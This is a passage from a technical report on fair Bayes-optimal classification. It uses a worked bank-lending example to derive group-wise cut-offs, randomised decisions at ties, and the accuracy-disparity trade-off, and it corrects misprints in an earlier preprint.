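This completes the comparison within the family. To compare f_t with all other classifiers, we need the version of the lemma for "at most" limits. Because the multiplier is positive and f_t reaches the limit exactly, f_t is the most accurate of all classifiers with Dis(f) ≤ δ. Every classifier that satisfies the two-sided limit |Dis(f)| ≤ δ also satisfies this one-sided limit, and f_t satisfies both because its disparity is δ. It is therefore also the most accurate classifier with |Dis(f)| ≤ δ, and the lower limit, −δ, does not affect the solution.

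If D(0) < −δ, the advantage of group 0 is too large. Multiplying all the weights by −1 reverses the sign of the disparity and reduces the problem to the previous case. The multiplier is negative, the classifier's disparity is exactly −δ, and the upper limit has no effect. Zeng and colleagues (2022) handle demographic disparity in the same way. They multiply the weight by the sign of the unconstrained disparity, solve the one-sided problem, and check that the solution satisfies the two-sided limit.

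Without ties, the optimal classifier is also unique, apart from differences on a set of applicants with probability zero, because the product in the lemma's proof is then strictly positive wherever another classifier makes a different decision. If D(t) equals δ over a range of t, no applicant who affects the disparity has a switching point in that range, and all the multipliers in it give the same accuracy.

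In the example, the unconstrained disparity D(0) is 0.125, so any δ below that puts the bank in the case D(0) > δ. At δ = 0.05, the bank solves 0.125 − 3.75t = 0.05, which gives t = 0.02. At δ = 0, the solution is t = 1/30.

| Disparity level | t | Cut-off, group 1 | Cut-off, group 0 | Loan rate, group 1 | Loan rate, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% |
| δ = 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.5125 | 0.45 | 48.75% | 43.75% |
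| δ = 0 | 1/30 | 0.521 | 0.417 | 47.9% | 47.9% |

Among 10,000 applicants, limiting disparity to 0.05 denies loans to 100 people in group 1 who would otherwise get them and gives loans to 125 people in group 0 who otherwise would not. Under this limit, an applicant with a 48% chance of repaying gets a loan in group 0 but not in group 1.

### One cut-off for each group

For a general linear measure, the bar 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x,a) can be different for every applicant. A bilinear measure has w(x,a) = s_a·η_a(x) + b_a, so η appears on both sides of the inequality. Collecting the terms with η on the left gives

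(2 − t·s_a)·η_a(x) > 1 + t·b_a.

If 2 − t·s_a is positive, we can divide by it. The rule then predicts 1 when

η_a(x) > (1 + t·b_a)/(2 − t·s_a),

and the right-hand side depends only on the group. This is a group-wise threshold rule. However much the bank knows about an applicant, the only things that matter for the decision are the group and the chance of repaying.

The threshold formula is valid only when 2 − t·s_a is positive. The preprint leaves out this condition, and a wrong t can violate it. Suppose the lender in the example limits disparity of opportunity and tries t = 1. Group 1 applicants who would repay make up p_{1,1} = 0.4 of the population, so s_1 = 1/0.4 = 2.5 and 2 − t·s_1 = −0.5. The original inequality becomes 2η − 1 > 2.5η, which no applicant satisfies, so the lender should refuse everyone in group 1. But the threshold formula gives a cut-off of 1/(−0.5) = −2, so the lender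 would approve everyone in the group.

This cannot happen at the correct t for any of the three standard measures, as *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* proves when the data are curves. The table gives the cut-offs and the range in which t(δ) always lies.

| Limit on | Cut-off, group 1 | Cut-off, group 0 | Range of t |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 1/2 + t/(2p_1) | 1/2 − t/(2p_0) | −min(p_1, p_0) to min(p_1, p_0) |
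| DO | p_{1,1}/(2p_{1,1} − t) | p_{0,1}/(2p_{0,1} + t) | −p_{0,1} to p_{1,1} |
| PD | (p_{1,0} + t)/(2p_{1,0} + t) | (p_{0,0} − t)/(2p_{0,0} − t) | −p_{1,0} to p_{0,0} |

The ranges for t end where a cut-off reaches 0 or 1. With a limit on opportunity, for example, the cut-off for group 1 reaches 1 at t = p_{1,1}. At that point the bank lends to nobody in group 1, so the disparity in favour of that group has gone and there is no reason to increase t further. Within the ranges in the table, 2 − t·s_a is at least 1.

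For demographic disparity, both cut-offs have the form 1/2 + (2a − 1)t/(2p_a). The preprint's Corollary 4.3 omits the 2 from the denominator, which doubles the distance each cut-off moves from 1/2. The correct formula is in the 2022 report and in a paper on estimation from finite samples by Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*. If the lender in the example used the misprinted formula at δ = 0, its cut-offs would be 0.542 and 0.333 instead of 0.521 and 0.417. It would lend to 45.8% of group 1 and 58.3% of group 0, turning a gap of 12.5 percentage points in favour of group 1 into an equal gap in favour of group 0. The corollary's formulas for t also contain an error, adding the two groups' rates instead of subtracting one from the other.

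For all three measures, a positive t raises the cut-off for group 1 above 1/2 and lowers the cut-off for group 0 below it, and both move further from 1/2 as t grows. *FairRR* (2024), a method for altering training data to make classifiers fairer, relies on this pattern. It writes the cut-off for group a as (1 + (2a − 1)T_a(t))/2, where T_1 and T_0 are non-decreasing functions that are zero at t = 0.

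### What the multiplier does to the price of a mistake

The formulas for DO and PD are easier to understand as changes in what a mistake costs. For any t, the rule f_t minimises

error rate + t × disparity,

because f_t makes the better choice for each applicant separately once disparity has a price. The error rate counts each bad loan as one error and each refusal of a good borrower as one error. A true positive rate is 1 minus the share of good borrowers whom the bank refuses. Adding t times the disparity of opportunity therefore changes the price of refusing good borrowers and leaves the price of bad loans alone:

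- refusing a good borrower in group 1 counts as 1 − t/p_{1,1} errors
- refusing a good borrower in group 0 counts as 1 + t/p_{0,1} errors.

Under a limit on predictive disparity, refusing a good borrower still counts as one error, but a bad loan counts as 1 + t/p_{1,0} errors in group 1 and 1 − t/p_{0,0} in group 0. With these counts as weights, the best cut-off in each case is the weight of a bad loan divided by the sum of the two weights, which gives the formulas in the table.

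For the lender in the example, t is 0.032 at exact equality of opportunity. Borrowers who would repay make up 0.4 of the population in group 1 and 0.08 in group 0. Refusing one of them counts as 0.92 errors in group 1 and 1.4 errors in group 0, so the cut-offs are 1/1.92 = 0.521 and 1/2.4 = 0.417.

The measures also differ in how they treat applicants whose outcome is certain. Under a limit on opportunity, the bank never lends to an applicant who is certain to default, because such a loan does not raise the true positive rate. Under a limit on predictive disparity, it never refuses an applicant who is certain to repay. A limit on demographic disparity gives neither guarantee, because every loan counts equally towards the loan rate. For example, if t = p_0, the cut-off for group 0 is zero.

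The next table compares the three limits for the same lender.

| Limit on | Disparity without a limit | t and cut-offs (group 1, group 0) at δ = 0.05 | t and cut-offs (group 1, group 0) at δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 0.125 | t = 0.02; 0.5125, 0.45 | t = 0.033; 0.521, 0.417 |
| DO | 0.141 | t = 0.019; 0.512, 0.447 | t = 0.032; 0.521, 0.417 |
| PD | 0.031 | t = 0; 0.5, 0.5 | t = 0.011; 0.507, 0.477 |

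A lender that cares about predictive disparity can leave its rule unchanged at δ = 0.05, because the rule already meets the limit. At δ = 0 the limits on DD and DO lead to the same classifier, which would generally not happen with other distributions. In this example, the chances of repaying in group 0 are distributed like those in group 1 multiplied by 0.8, so a cut-off for group 0 that is 0.8 times the cut-off for group 1 equalises both the loan rates and the true positive rates.

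### Why the smaller group's cut-off moves further

When demographic disparity is limited to 0.05, the cut-off rises by 0.0125 for group 1 and falls by 0.05 for group 0. The cut-off for group a moves by t/(2p_a), where p_a is that group's share of the population. Group 0 is a quarter the size of group 1, so its cut-off moves four times as far.

Demographic disparity compares percentages, and changing a percentage takes fewer people in a small group. Suppose 8,000 of the bank's 10,000 applicants are in group 1 and 2,000 are in group 0. The bank can narrow the gap by one percentage point by refusing another 80 people in group 1 or by lending to another 20 in group 0. Because it needs to change only a quarter as many decisions in group 0, each change there can reduce accuracy by up to four times as much as a change in group 1 without increasing the total loss.

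At the optimal cut-offs, the two ways of narrowing the gap add the same number of expected errors. Refusing a person with a 51.25% chance of repaying adds 2 × 0.5125 − 1 = 0.025 expected errors, so 80 such refusals add 2. Lending to a person with a 45% chance adds 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.1, so 20 such loans also add 2.

Suppose the bank thought it fairer to move both cut-offs by the same distance. To bring the disparity down to 0.05, it would need cut-offs of 0.533 for group 1 and 0.467 for group 0. At these cut-offs, the last percentage point of the change in group 1 adds about 5.3 errors, while a further percentage point in group 0 would add only about 1.3. The bank could therefore make fewer errors at the same disparity by lowering both cut-offs until the two increases in errors were equal, which happens at 0.5125 and 0.45. Zeng and colleagues give the same reason in the 2022 report, explaining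 that the shift depends on group size because smaller departures from the unconstrained rule preserve more accuracy.

For the other two measures, how far a group's cut-off moves depends on how many of its members are in the class that the measure compares. When t is small, the cut-off for group a moves by about t/(4p_{a,1}) under a limit on opportunity and by about t/(4p_{a,0}) under a limit on predictive disparity. So if two groups are the same size but one has fewer people who would repay, an opportunity limit moves that group's cut-off further.

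### When the two kinds of mistake have different costs

A bank may lose more on a default than it forgoes by turning away a good borrower. Let c, between 0 and 1, be the cost of a bad loan and 1 − c the cost of refusing a good borrower. The bank now wants to minimise

R_c(f) = c·P(Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) + (1 − c)·P(Ŷ = 0, Y = 1).

Compared with refusing an applicant, lending changes the expected cost by c·(1 − η) − (1 − c)·η = c − η. This is still linear in f, so the lemma applies with φ_0 = η_a(x) − c in place of 2η_a(x) − 1. The optimal rule predicts 1 when

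η_a(x) > c + t·w(x,a),

with t again the value closest to zero that meets the limit. For a bilinear measure the cut-off for group a is (c + t·b_a)/(1 − t·s_a), provided that 1 − t·s_a is positive. The 2022 report has this result for demographic disparity, and the preprint extends it to every linear measure. The detention decisions that Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied fit the same form, with c as the cost of detaining a defendant.

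At c = 1/2 the rule has t·w where the earlier one has (t/2)·w. The two agree because R_c at c = 1/2 is half the error rate, which makes t half as large. The formula in the preprint's corollary, which is missing the 2, would be correct with this smaller t, but the corollary uses the larger one.

Suppose the lender regards a bad loan as three times as costly as a missed good borrower, so that c = 0.75. Without a limit on disparity, it uses a cut-off of 0.75 for everyone and lends to 25% of group 1 but only 6.25% of group 0. The stricter standard increases the disparity from 0.125 to 0.1875 because few people in group 0 have a chance of repaying above 75%. With multiplier t, the disparity is 0.1875 − 7.5t, so a limit of δ = 0.05 gives t ≈ 0.018 and cut-offs of about 0.773 for group 1 and 0.658 for group 0. The cut-off for group 0 again moves four times as far as the one for group 1, but both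 move almost twice as far as they did when the two mistakes were equally costly.

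## When must the optimal classifier decide at random?

Without ties, D(t) falls continuously, so the bank can reach any disparity level it needs by choosing t. But many lenders have information that takes only a few values, such as an income band or a credit grade. Everyone in a group with the same grade then has the same η and the same switching point. When t reaches that point, all their decisions change together and the disparity jumps. If δ lies inside the jump, the bank can reach it only by lending to some of these applicants and refusing others.

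### A limit in the middle of a jump

Suppose two groups are of equal size, and the weight w_DD is 2 in group 1 and −2 in group 0. The switching points are (2η − 1)/w.

| Chance of repaying | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | Switching point, group 1 | Switching point, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 30% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 20% | none | 0.1 | – |
| 0.2 | 40% | 70% | −0.3 | 0.3 |

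With a cut-off of 1/2, the bank lends to 60% of group 1 and 30% of group 0. The demographic disparity is 0.3 and the error rate is 18.5%. As t rises from zero, the bank's decisions stay the same until t = 0.1, when the cut-off for group 1 reaches 0.6. Just above t = 0.1, the bank refuses everyone in group 1 with a 60% chance of repaying, and the disparity falls to 0.1.

Now let δ be 0.2. At t = 0.1, the applicants with η = 0.6 are on the threshold, and under the lemma the bank can lend to them with any probability. Lending to half of them brings the loan rate in group 1 to 50% and the disparity to 0.2. The other half make up 5% of all applicants, and each refusal adds 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 expected errors, so the error rate rises by 1 percentage point to 19.5%. The multiplier is positive and the rule reaches the limit exactly, so no classifier within the limit has a lower error rate.

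The laboratory randomized in the same way when it rejected on a tenth of its "raised" readings. A bank that doesn't want to randomize can stay below the limit instead, as most testers do in practice. It would then refuse everyone with η = 0.6, which adds 0.02 to the error rate instead of 0.01, and no deterministic rule within the limit has a lower error rate.

At exact parity, randomisation makes a much bigger difference. The multiplier has to rise to 0.3, where applicants in group 0 with a 20% chance of repaying reach the threshold. Lending to one in seven of them brings the loan rate in group 0 to 40%, the same as in group 1, and the error rate is 23.5%. Without randomisation, the loan rate in group 1 can only be a multiple of 20%, while in group 0 it can only be 0, 30%, 70% or 100%. The only deterministic rules with parity are therefore to refuse everybody or to lend to everybody. Refusing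 everybody is the better of the two, with an error rate of 48.5%.

*On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a similar example in which randomisation lowers the error rate at parity from 1/2 to 3/8. It also shows that the best rule with exact demographic parity lends to the same top share r of each group, and that r can always be chosen so that the cutoff in one group falls between two kinds of applicant. The rule then needs to randomise only in the other group. In the lending example r is 40%, the share of group 1 with η = 0.9.

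### The theorem with ties

The preprint by Zeng and colleagues has a version of the main theorem that requires no assumption about ties. The rule f_{t,τ} matches f_t, except that applicants exactly on the threshold get a loan with probability τ(x,a), where the tie-breaking function τ takes values between 0 and 1.

Each t now gives a range of disparities instead of a single number. Refusing every tied applicant with a positive weight and lending to every tied applicant with a negative weight gives the smallest disparity, D_min(t). Doing the opposite gives the largest, D_max(t). In the example the ranges are as follows.

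| t | D_min(t) | D_max(t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 |

Neither D_min nor D_max ever increases with t. As t approaches any value from below, D_min approaches D_max at that value, so there are no gaps between the ranges. (D_min is continuous from the right and D_max from the left; the preprint prints D_min for both.) The multiplier is again the t closest to zero that makes the limit attainable:

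- if D_min(0) ≤ δ and D_max(0) ≥ −δ, then t(δ) = 0
- if D_min(0) > δ, then t(δ) is the smallest t with D_min(t) ≤ δ
- if D_max(0) < −δ, then t(δ) is the largest t with D_max(t) ≥ −δ.

By the theorem, for this t some τ makes f_{t,τ} a fair Bayes-optimal classifier. Its disparity is within the limit in the first case, exactly δ in the second and exactly −δ in the third. The preprint states the conditions for the three cases in terms of D_min(t) and D_max(t), but they make sense only at t = 0, where the proof evaluates them.

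The preprint also gives a formula for τ. Start by refusing everyone on the threshold, and let D_0 be the resulting disparity. In the second case, if D_0 is below δ, the bank lends to a fraction

(δ − D_0)/(D_max − D_0)

of the tied applicants with positive weights. If D_0 is above δ, it lends to a fraction (D_0 − δ)/(D_0 − D_min) of those with negative weights. At δ = 0.2 in the example, the first fraction is (0.2 − 0.1)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 1/2. At δ = 0 the second is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 1/7.

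The 2022 report gives an earlier, less reliable method for demographic parity. Its formulas omit δ, and when both groups have tied applicants, it refuses loans to all the tied applicants in group 1. If D_0 is below δ, the method cannot raise the disparity to δ, because lending to tied applicants in group 0 only lowers it further.

Other choices of τ are just as good if they give the same disparity. For a tied applicant, 2η − 1 equals t·w, so granting the loan changes the disparity in proportion to w and the expected error in proportion to −t·w. The ratio between the two changes is therefore the same for every tied applicant. The bank can go through the tied kinds of applicant one at a time, making the same decision for everyone of a kind, until the next kind would take the disparity past δ. It needs to randomize only for that kind.

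Even then, the bank may be able to avoid tossing a coin. Suppose half of the applicants with η = 0.6 rent their homes and half own them, and both halves repay equally often. Lending only to the renters gives the same disparity and the same error rate as a coin toss. If the data include any continuous feature, the bank can find a split of the right size. The optimal classifier therefore has to randomise only when the applicants on the threshold are identical in everything the bank records. Choosing by home ownership is arbitrary, though, and a home-owner who is refused a loan might well prefer a coin toss.

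### Equal accuracy puts a whole group on the threshold

Ties can also occur when no two applicants have the same chance of repaying. Suppose the bank has to be equally accurate in both groups, so the disparity is P(Ŷ = Y | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = Y | A = 0). Applying the earlier formula for accuracy to each group separately gives

difference in accuracy = κ + E[f(X,A)·w(X,A)], with w(x,a) = (2a − 1)(2η_a(x) − 1)/p_a.

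The constant κ = P(Y = 0 | A = 1) − P(Y = 0 | A = 0) is the difference when the bank refuses everyone. A linear measure has no such constant, but the lemma still applies here because κ only shifts the required level of the average from δ to δ − κ.

With this weight, the rule 2η − 1 > t·w becomes

- (1 − t/p_1)·(2η_1(x) − 1) > 0 in group 1
- (1 + t/p_0)·(2η_0(x) − 1) > 0 in group 0.

Each cut-off stays at 1/2 as long as the first factor is positive in both lines. Suppose the bank's predictions are more accurate for group 1 by more than δ, so that t has to rise from zero. The predictions stay the same until t = p_1, where the inequality for group 1 becomes 0 > 0 for every applicant and the whole group is on the threshold. For any larger t, the bank would predict the less likely outcome for everyone in group 1.

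The optimum is therefore at t = p_1, with a τ that makes the predictions for group 1 just inaccurate enough to reduce the gap to δ. The bank can reduce the gap only this way, because its predictions for group 0 are already as accurate as the features allow. The overall error rate rises by p_1 times the reduction in the gap, whichever additional mistakes the bank chooses.

In the lending example, the unconstrained rule is right for 80% of group 1 and 83% of group 0, so group 0 has the advantage and t falls to −p_0 = −0.5. To make the accuracies equal, the bank could refuse one in eight of the applicants in group 0 who have a 90% chance of repaying. Alternatively, it could lend to one in fourteen of the applicants in group 0 who have a 20% chance. Both classifiers are optimal, but they raise the error rate from 18.5% to 20% without improving any decisions in group 1.

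This case also shows that ties can occur even under the preprint's assumption of densities. If η_a(X) has a density, so does w(X,a), but at t = p_1 everyone in group 1 is tied. The formula for group-wise cut-offs then gives 0/0.

Zeng and colleagues cover "overall accuracy equality" in an appendix to the 2022 report, and their cut-offs do change with t. This is because they compare the sum of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of people with Y = 0 for whom the classifier predicts 0) instead of accuracy. The sum weights the two rates equally, while accuracy weights them by how many people have each label. The two weight functions agree, up to a factor of 2, only if half of each group has Y = 1. In that case the appendix's formula also leaves both cut-offs at 1/2 for every t, so changing t cannot narrow the gap.

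Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, object to equalising error rates by randomising decisions in the group with fewer errors. Randomising makes predictions worse for that group without improving them for the other, so neither group would choose the new classifier. They propose collecting more information about the people who are harder to classify. They tested both approaches on data about Mexican household poverty and adult incomes, using the same average number of features per person. Collecting more features for one group than for the other equalised the true positive rates with substantially fewer errors in both groups than randomisation did. The theorem still holds, because it compares classifiers that use the same features, but the result suggests that a lender with unequal accuracy should look for better data before making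 any predictions worse.

### Do coin tosses treat like applicants alike?

At δ = 0.2 in the lending example, two people in group 1 with the same income and the same 60% chance of repaying can get different answers. The same person can also get different answers on different occasions, as Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) describes how a client could exploit this by asking the bank to rerun the model until the loan is approved. (Its example concerns equalised odds, which can require randomisation even without ties.) If everyone with η = 0.6 applied twice, 75% of them would get a loan and the disparity would be 0.25. With more attempts, the disparity would rise back towards 0.3.

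The bank can stop this by fixing the outcome of the draw in advance. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, study how closely a deterministic rule can approximate a randomised one. Their method uses a hash function, a fixed formula whose output looks random, to turn each applicant's data into a threshold between 0 and 1. The bank lends if f(x,a) reaches that threshold, so applying again with the same data gives the same answer. Over many different applicants, the share who get loans is close to the average of f. But if the bank records only income and group, everyone with η = 0.6 gets the same threshold, so the bank would have to add something like a customer number to tell applicants apart.

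Hashing does not help with the complaint about similar people, because two almost identical applicants get unrelated thresholds. Wu and colleagues prove that it can be almost as bad in this respect as deciding every case by a coin toss. They also analyse a simpler method, which draws one random threshold r and lends to everyone with f(x,a) ≥ r. The chance that two applicants get different decisions is then the difference between their values of f, so applicants with equal values always get the same decision. But the totals become less predictable. In the example, the bank would lend either to everyone with η = 0.6 or to none of them, with equal probability. The disparity would be 0.3 or 0.1, so the bank would break its limit half the time. As a compromise, Wu and colleagues propose hash functions that tend to give similar applicants the same output.

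*On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) argues that choosing at random between two unfair classifiers can be fair. Disparity is linear in f, so the disparities of the two classifiers can cancel out on average. A single draw for everyone also weakens this argument, because if the bank draws once and keeps the result, all its applicants face the same unfair classifier. A separate draw for each applicant avoids this, but then identical applicants can get different answers.

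Another argument for the coin toss is that everyone on the threshold has the same chance of a loan, while a fixed cut-off gives opposite answers to people just above and just below it. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that for certain ways of scoring people, no deterministic classifier can keep differences in treatment in proportion to differences in features. A threshold drawn from a continuous distribution can, because the probability of a favourable decision then changes gradually. But this supports a smoother rule than the fair Bayes-optimal classifier, which tosses a coin only for ties. In the example, the chance of a loan in group 1 still jumps from 0 to 1/2 at η = 0.6 and then to 1 above it. Spreading the randomness over a wider range of η would reduce accuracy, because the bank would sometimes refuse applicants above the optimal cut-off and lend to others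 below it.

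## How much accuracy does a lower disparity cost?

A limit on disparity reduces the number of classifiers the bank can choose from, so it can raise the lowest possible error rate but never reduce it. To measure the increase, let R(f) be the error rate of a classifier f, and define the trade-off function

T(δ) = the lowest R(f) among all classifiers with |Dis(f)| ≤ δ.

Zeng and colleagues again leave out the absolute value in their preprint. This makes no difference when group 1 starts with the advantage, as we assume below.

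The lender with groups of unequal size has a simple trade-off function. Without a limit, it misclassifies 25% of group 1 and 28.75% of group 0, or 25.75% of all applicants. Moving a cut-off away from 1/2 by a distance h adds 0.8h² to the overall error rate in group 1 and 0.25h² in group 0. The optimal rule moves the cut-offs by 0.625t and 2.5t, which adds 1.875t² in total. Since t = (0.125 − δ)/3.75, this gives

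T(δ) = 0.2575 + (2/15)·(0.125 − δ)² for δ up to 0.125,

and T(δ) = 0.2575 for any larger δ.

| Disparity level | t | Error rate | Errors per 10,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 or more | 0 | 0.2575 | 2,575 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.2576 | 2,576 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.25825 | 2,582.5 |
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.2596 | 2,596 |

Removing the whole gap adds about 21 errors per 10,000 applicants, but the increase is very uneven. Removing the first percentage point adds 0.13 errors, and removing the last adds 3.2, 24 times as many.

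### Why each further reduction costs more

The trade-off function is convex for every linear disparity measure, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. To prove this, take the best classifier f_1 at level δ_1 and the best classifier f_2 at level δ_2. For each applicant, the bank uses f_1 with probability λ and f_2 otherwise. Error and disparity are both averages, so the mixture has an error rate of λT(δ_1) + (1 − λ)T(δ_2) and a disparity no larger than λδ_1 + (1 − λ)δ_2. The best classifier at that level must do at least as well as the mixture, so

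T(λδ_1 + (1 − λ)δ_2) ≤ λT(δ_1) + (1 − λ)T(δ_2).

In the example, mixing the unconstrained rule and the parity rule half and half gives a disparity of 0.0625 and adds about 10 errors per 10,000. The optimal rule with that disparity adds only 5.

This proof also works when there are ties, provided the bank is willing to randomise its decisions. In the earlier example with ties, T falls in a straight line from 23.5% at δ = 0 to 20.5% at δ = 0.1, and then in a less steep line to 18.5% at δ = 0.3. Without randomisation, T would start at 48.5% and fall in steps, so it would not be convex.

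### The multiplier as a price

Suppose again that there are no ties and D(0) is positive, and take two levels δ_1 < δ_2 no greater than D(0). Zeng and colleagues prove that

t(δ_2)·(δ_2 − δ_1) ≤ T(δ_1) − T(δ_2) ≤ t(δ_1)·(δ_2 − δ_1).

Their proof adds up the errors on all the applicants whose decisions change between the two levels. (It contains misprints: in one integral the set of applicants with positive weights appears instead of the set with negative weights, and in the lower bound t(δ_1) appears once in place of t(δ_2).) A shorter proof uses the fact that f_t minimises error + t × disparity. At the multiplier t(δ_2), the best classifier for δ_2 therefore has a total no higher than the best classifier for δ_1:

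T(δ_2) + t(δ_2)·δ_2 ≤ T(δ_1) + t(δ_2)·δ_1.

Rearranging gives the lower bound. The same comparison at the multiplier t(δ_1) gives the upper bound.

For the lender, going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0 must add between 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and 0.033 × 0.05 = 0.0017 to the error rate. The actual increase is 0.0013. Wherever t(δ) is continuous, the multipliers at the two levels converge as the levels move closer together, so the slope of T at δ is −t(δ). The multiplier is therefore the rate at which accuracy falls as disparity is reduced. At δ = 0.05 it is 0.02, so narrowing the gap by another percentage point lowers accuracy by about 0.0002, which is 2 more errors per 10,000 applicants.

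In the classical theory of testing, the power of the most powerful test is a concave function of its level α, with slope equal to the critical value k. The concavity can be proved by mixing two tests. In the laboratory example, the test at level 0.05 rejects on some of the "raised" readings, where the likelihood ratio is 3, so raising the level to 0.06 adds 0.03 to the power. Accuracy, 1 − T(δ), is likewise a concave function of δ, with slope t(δ).

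### Classifiers that cannot be improved on both counts

A classifier is Pareto optimal if no other classifier is better on either error or absolute disparity without being worse on the other. These classifiers form the fair Pareto frontier. Zeng and colleagues show that it contains every f_t with t between 0 and t(0), and that any other classifier on the frontier has the same error and disparity as one of these. For the lender, t runs from 0 to 1/30. A multiplier of 0.05 would overshoot parity, giving group 0 an advantage of 6 percentage points, and the classifier's error rate would be 0.2622, so the parity rule is better on both error and disparity.

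Rules that are fair but not on the frontier can be expensive. The lender could reach exact parity in any of the following ways.

| Method | Cut-off, group 1 | Cut-off, group 0 | Added error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal rule | 0.521 | 0.417 | 0.0021 |
| Lower the cut-off for group 0 only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0025 |
| Move both by the same distance | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.0032 |
| Raise the cut-off for group 1 only | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |

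A lender who used the last method might conclude that parity adds 125 errors per 10,000, but 104 of them come from the choice of method.

To choose δ, the bank has to decide, on the basis of ethics, law or its own policy, how many additional errors it would accept to narrow the gap by a percentage point. If it would accept 2 per 10,000 applicants, it should choose δ = 0.05, where t = 0.02. The number of decisions that change is also much larger than the net increase in errors. At δ = 0.05, the bank makes only 7.5 additional errors per 10,000 applicants, but it changes 225 decisions, 100 of them against members of group 1.

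### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Without ties, t is positive for every δ below D(0), so a disparity limit that rules out the most accurate classifier always reduces accuracy. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, call the trade-off inherent. They propose the optimal curve as a benchmark for fair learning methods, since no method can have a lower error rate at the same disparity. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026), which uses the ratio between the groups' risks instead of the difference, similarly argues that for some tasks no system can combine perfect fairness with minimal cost. This doesn't establish how large the loss is in a typical task.

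*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that the trade-off depends on the fairness measure. It cites Zhao and Gordon's result that demographic parity adds error when the groups have different base rates (shares of people with Y = 1). It also cites work by Rodolfa and colleagues on several public-policy problems, where reducing gaps in the true positive rate lowered precision very little. The theory above is compatible with both findings. T is flat at D(0), so modest reductions in disparity should lower accuracy very little. When base rates differ, a perfect predictor violates only demographic parity, as we saw earlier.

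Parity can leave accuracy unchanged even when base rates differ. Suppose 90% of one group and 80% of the other would repay, and the bank has no information that separates good borrowers from bad ones. The most accurate rule is then to lend to everybody, which already satisfies parity.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that many real models are not on the frontier. Under US disparate impact law, a firm can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that produces unequal results. Even if the firm shows that its policy serves a legitimate business goal, the plaintiff can win by producing an alternative that serves the goal equally well with less disparity. Such alternatives often exist, because many models can be equally accurate and still select different people. In some of the paper's experiments, randomly generating models of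 the same type reduced disparity on new data, sometimes without losing accuracy.

This does not contradict the theory, in which the best classifier at each level is unique only when the bank knows η exactly. But it means a firm cannot defend its current model by pointing to the shape of T. A plaintiff also cannot rely only on good results from existing data. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in an old dataset and everyone in a new one. It has perfect accuracy on the first and zero disparity on the second, but nobody would want to use it.

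Better data can improve accuracy and fairness together. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) studies property tax assessments using 26 million home sales in 2,844 US counties. Assessors often have too little information about individual homes, so their estimates are too close to the local average. Owners of cheap homes then pay too much tax and owners of expensive homes too little. Adding property characteristics to simulated assessment models improved accuracy in most cases, and in more than 99% of those cases it also improved fairness. Fairness here means how disproportionately the tax burden fell on cheaper homes, which is not one of the disparities considered in this report. The study does not establish whether assessors would eventually reach a frontier where accuracy and fairness conflict.

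New features change the lender's η and therefore its trade-off function T. The new T is never higher than the old one at any δ, because the lender can always ignore the new features. But reducing disparity can add more error than it did before. If the lender could predict repayment perfectly, its error rate without a disparity limit would fall from 0.2575 to zero. It would lend to 50% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, and the way to reach parity with the least added error would be to lend to another 10% of group 0, all of whom would default. This would raise the error rate to 0.02. The increase is almost ten times as large as with the old features, but the error rate at parity is still far lower than the old 0.2596.

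### Errors measured against biased labels

The trade-off function measures error against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose the lender's records list one in five borrowers in group 0 who repaid as having defaulted, regardless of their features. The true chance of repaying in group 0 is then η/0.8, which is uniform on [0, 1], just as in group 1. The table evaluates the same three classifiers against the recorded labels and against the true ones.

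| Disparity level | Error rate by the records | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.2575 | 0.2531 |
| δ = 0.05 | 0.2583 | 0.2509 |
| δ = 0 | 0.2596 | 0.2504 |

Removing the disparity makes the bank's decisions more accurate here, because the limit happens to move the cut-offs towards where they should have been, but accuracy measured against the bank's records falls. The bank cannot tell from its records whether they are wrong in this way or correct, since the recorded data would look the same in both cases.

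Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, make this argument about COMPAS. The data record who was rearrested, which they regard as a racially biased measure of who reoffends. They conclude that the usual estimates overstate how much accuracy is lost to fairness limits, and that these limits can improve predictions of violent crime. Their case against taking rearrest as the truth is strong, but it also makes the size of any improvement hard to establish because, as they say, reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes.

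Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, simulated credit-market data for a "real" world and for a fair world in which group membership has no causal effect on the outcome. They then trained models on the real-world data with increasingly strong penalties for demographic disparity. As the penalty increased, the models performed worse on real-world test data and better on fair-world test data. They found the same pattern, though with small changes in performance, in 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where they used statistical adjustments to approximate the fair world.

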